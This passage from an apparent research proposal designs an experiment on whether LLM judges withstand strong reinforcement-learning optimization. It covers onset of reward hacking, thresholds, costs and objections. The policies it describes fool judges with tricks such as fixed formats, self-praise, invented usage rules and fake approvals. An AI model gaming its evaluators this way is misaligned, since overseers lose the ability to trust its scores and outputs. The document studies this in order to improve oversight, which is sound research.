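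The feature must also be something the policy can reliably write. When Wang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B for each of their features, it produced three of them at least 95% of the time but the fixed format only 66% of the time. During training, the share of high-scoring responses with the fixed format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and a larger bonus didn't speed this up. A policy may therefore fail to exploit such a feature only because it has trouble producing it.

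For the runs that start from known tricks, the experimenters first train the policy on a set of examples, about 3% of which contain a trick, much as Lyu and colleagues did. The tricks could include the invented usage rules from Liu and colleagues' experiment and the fake approvals that Kenton and colleagues found. If the tricks disappear during training against the strongest judge, that is good evidence that the judge can resist them. If they become more common, the judge has a serious weakness that the ordinary runs may have missed by luck.

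The models on the reference panel should come from different developers than the judges, and nobody should train a judge on the panel's verdicts. Even then, the panel and the judges may share errors. In Zhou's audit, three judges from different families all accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 if their errors had been independent. The experimenters can make the same comparison between each judge and the panel on the known-answer tasks. If the panel accepts more and more wrong answers on those tasks, they should use only the human ratings for the open-ended tasks.

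### The stopping point and the thresholds

Every run lasts at least 1,200 steps, whatever its early results, because a shorter run could miss a late change like the one Liu and colleagues saw. Better judges may take longer to fail, so the nine main runs with the strongest judge continue to step 2,400.

An answer key makes it easy to measure accuracy every 50 steps. People rate the open-ended outputs from steps 0, 400 and 1,200, plus step 2,400 in the extended runs. The table gives a limit for each of the three survival criteria. The exact limits are judgement calls, but both sides should agree on them before training begins.

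| Criterion | Known-answer tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain | Final accuracy is at most 3 points below the initial level | Raters prefer the final version to the initial one at least 45% of the time |
| No late decline | Final accuracy is at most 3 points below the level at step 400 | Raters prefer the final version to the one from step 400 at least 45% of the time |
| Steady discrimination | The judge's discrimination is at most 10 points lower on the trained policy than on the answer-key policy | Raters' preference for the judge's top-scored output falls by at most 10 points |

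A judge passes a test if the whole 95% interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval crosses the limit, the result is undecided. Counting such results as passes could make any judge look safe in a small enough experiment.

The policy trained with the answer key is the comparison. It has also improved, so its remaining mistakes are subtle too, but it never trained against the judge. The experimenters should compare checkpoints of the two policies that have similar accuracy.

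A judge could pass all three tests without the policy improving at all. The results should therefore also include the policy's gain as a share of the gain from training with the answer key. If that share is 5%, the judge has survived, but the experiment hasn't shown that strong optimization against it yields good work.

For each pair of judge and policy, raters make 780 decisive comparisons between the policy's versions from steps 400 and 1,200, and another 190 between its initial and final versions. They also compare the judge's top-scored output with a random one for the same request, making 190 decisive comparisons at the start of training and 190 at the end. If 40% of comparisons are ties, raters need to make 2,250 comparisons per pair to get this many decisive ones. The main tests pool the three policies trained against each judge, with a correction for testing four judges to limit false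 alarms.

### The analysis

The analysis should show whether judges will keep up as both models improve. Let J be the judge's ability and P the policy's initial ability, each measured as the log-odds of solving a problem from the common set. The experimenters fit

ln(onset) = a + b × J + c × P

The coefficient c is zero if only the judge's ability matters, and equals −b if only the gap between the two models matters. If b + c is positive, improving both models by the same amount delays the onset, as the hopeful side would expect. The analysis includes runs in which the policy never fools the judge at the stated rate, and treats them as censored results.

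Each pair needs repeated runs because the onset varies by chance. In Wang's fitted model, the logarithm of the onset had a standard deviation of 0.22 between runs of the same pair. One run per pair can then distinguish two pairs only if their onsets differ by a factor of about 1.9. With three runs per pair, a factor of 1.4 is enough.

Before training, the experimenters should also record predictions of which judges will fail. Zhou proposes a risk score, the judge's initial false-positive rate multiplied by the share of the policy's answers that are wrong. A judge that accepts 65% of wrong answers from a policy that is wrong 79% of the time has a score of 0.51. In eight of Wang's pairs, this score tracked the plateau slightly better than AUC, with a correlation of 0.88 instead of 0.76. Each judge's break budget is a third possible predictor. If any of these predicts which judges fail, developers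 could screen judges without a long training run.

Setting the plan in advance won't prevent every problem. Wang recorded a cryptographic hash of the plan for each stage so that others could check that nobody changed it later. But the marking program accepted answers only in a required format, and some policies stopped using that format during training, so the program marked correct answers as wrong. Wang had to change the rule and mark the saved answers again. A short pilot would catch some such problems, and the experimenters should keep every output in case they need to re-mark it.

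A conclusion can also depend on the threshold, as Wang's comparison of policy sizes did. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the onset for the fixed format ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold. For self-praise in medical answers, it ranged only from step 460 to step 466. Conclusions about onset should therefore hold at two or more thresholds.

Finally, people should read the 50 highest-scoring outputs from each rated checkpoint without knowing the step or the score. Five of the researchers who worked with Wang and colleagues did something similar with 120 responses, and at least four of them agreed on 84% of the labels. Agreement might be lower here because the readers wouldn't know which trick to look for, as those researchers did.

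### What it would cost

Liu and colleagues used 32 A100s for the policy and 32 for the judge. Each run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or about 7,680 GPU-hours.

| Part | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| 36 main runs | 276,480 |
| Nine of these extended to step 2,400 | 69,120 |
| Nine answer-key runs, which need no judge | 34,560 |
| Six runs with a planted flaw | 46,080 |
| Six runs that start from known tricks | 46,080 |
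| Total | 472,320 |

The computing would cost about $945,000, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Raters would need 4,500 hours for the 12 pairs, assuming ten minutes per comparison, and about 650 more for the extended runs. At an assumed $50 an hour, they would cost about $258,000, bringing the total to roughly $1.2 million.

The estimate is rough. Liu and colleagues used reasoning judges with at most 8 billion parameters, so the two largest judges here would probably need more compute. Pairwise judging would increase the compute much further, since it made training take about six times as long on the same hardware.

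Wang's runs used less than 1% of the computing time of one run in this experiment, because the models were small and the judges gave one-word verdicts. A pilot on that scale could test the software and the marking rules. A team that has enough computing time for only one judge should choose the strongest and keep all the controls, which would take about 265,000 GPU-hours. This would show whether that judge survives strong optimization, but not whether better judges last longer.

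### How to read the results

Except in the last row, the table assumes that the answer-key policies improved and that the policies exploited the planted flaws.

| Result | Position it supports | Strength | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest judge passes every test with every policy, and known tricks die out | Hopeful | Strong for similar models and run lengths | Much longer runs and much more capable policies |
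| The strongest judge passes, but known tricks spread | Hopeful | Weak | Whether a longer run would find the tricks unaided |
| Judges fail only against policies more capable than themselves | Hopeful for training smaller models, doubtful for the most capable ones | Moderate | Whether a critic or another aid could make up for a weaker judge |
| Every judge fails, but better judges last longer | Doubtful | Moderate | Whether much better judges would outlast any practical run |
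| Every judge fails, and better judges last no longer | Doubtful | Strong | Whether a different method of judging would work |
| Judges pass on known-answer tasks but fail on open-ended ones | Doubtful about the tasks that most need judges | Strong | Whether the judge or the written goal was at fault |
| The panel's scores rise while human ratings fall | Doubtful | Strong | Whether any model can replace human ratings |
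| The answer key brings no gain, or the policies miss the planted flaws | Neither | None | The whole question |

When judges fail on open-ended tasks, specialists can help find the cause by grading the outputs strictly against the written goal. If the specialists, like the judge, give high marks to outputs that people dislike, the judge applied the goal correctly and the goal left something out. Those who expect judges to survive strong optimization could then write a better goal, but they would have to explain why the writers of the first one missed the problem when they had every chance to get the goal right.

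Both sides can quantify the strength of the evidence by stating probabilities beforehand. Suppose the doubters give the strongest judge a 10% chance of passing and the hopeful side gives it 70%. A pass is seven times as likely on the hopeful view, so an observer who started at even odds should move to 88% confidence in that view. A failure is three times as likely on the doubters' view, so it should move the same observer to 75% confidence in that view. If both sides give similar probabilities, the experiment can't settle their disagreement, and they should look for a test on which their predictions differ.

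### Objections

No finite test covers unlimited optimization, and even if the strongest judge survives all nine extended runs, that would give little assurance about much longer runs. The nine runs total 21,600 steps. If we assume for simplicity that failure is equally likely at every step, no failures in that many steps is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as one per 7,200 steps. At that rate, 28% of 2,400-step runs would fail, and so would 96% of runs ten times as long.

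But developers only need a judge that holds up for the length of the run they plan, and they can test that length directly. The runs that start from known tricks also help, because the policy doesn't need time to discover them. Those runs don't shorten the search for tricks that nobody has thought of, so the doubters may still ask for a longer test.

One broken judge doesn't show that the others would break too, which is one reason to test four. The experimenters can also show the outputs that broke one judge to the other three. Wang showed a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge answers marked wrong that had fooled Qwen judges. The answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge produced a fooled fraction of at most 0.05. Those that had fooled the two larger ones produced fractions between 0.07 and 0.36, although some were correct answers that the marking program had misread. If the outputs that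 break the strongest judge also fool the others, the failure is probably not peculiar to that judge.

If the strongest judge fails, the hopeful side should also get one chance to repair it, followed by three new runs. It could revise the prompt or add a critic. The critic would probably need to be trained alongside the policy, because critics that weren't gave no improvement over the judge alone in preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues. One repair is a fair limit because, with unlimited attempts, the hopeful side could keep going until some version happened to survive, and human ratings would become part of the process for improving the judge.

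Results from models this small may not carry over to the most capable ones, since larger policies may find new ways to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and policy had similar architectures and training data, so people overseeing a superhuman system might face different failures.

The best response is to use the small models to forecast the results for larger ones, then test the forecast. Before any larger run, the experimenters would publish the onset and final discrimination that their fitted trend implies. A developer could then train its newest model against its previous one, which Kenton and colleagues consider a natural way for AI development to proceed. If compute rises in proportion to model size, three 1,200-step runs with models ten times as large would take about 230,000 GPU-hours. If the forecast is badly wrong, developers shouldn't rely on the small-model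 results for larger systems, whichever side those results favoured.
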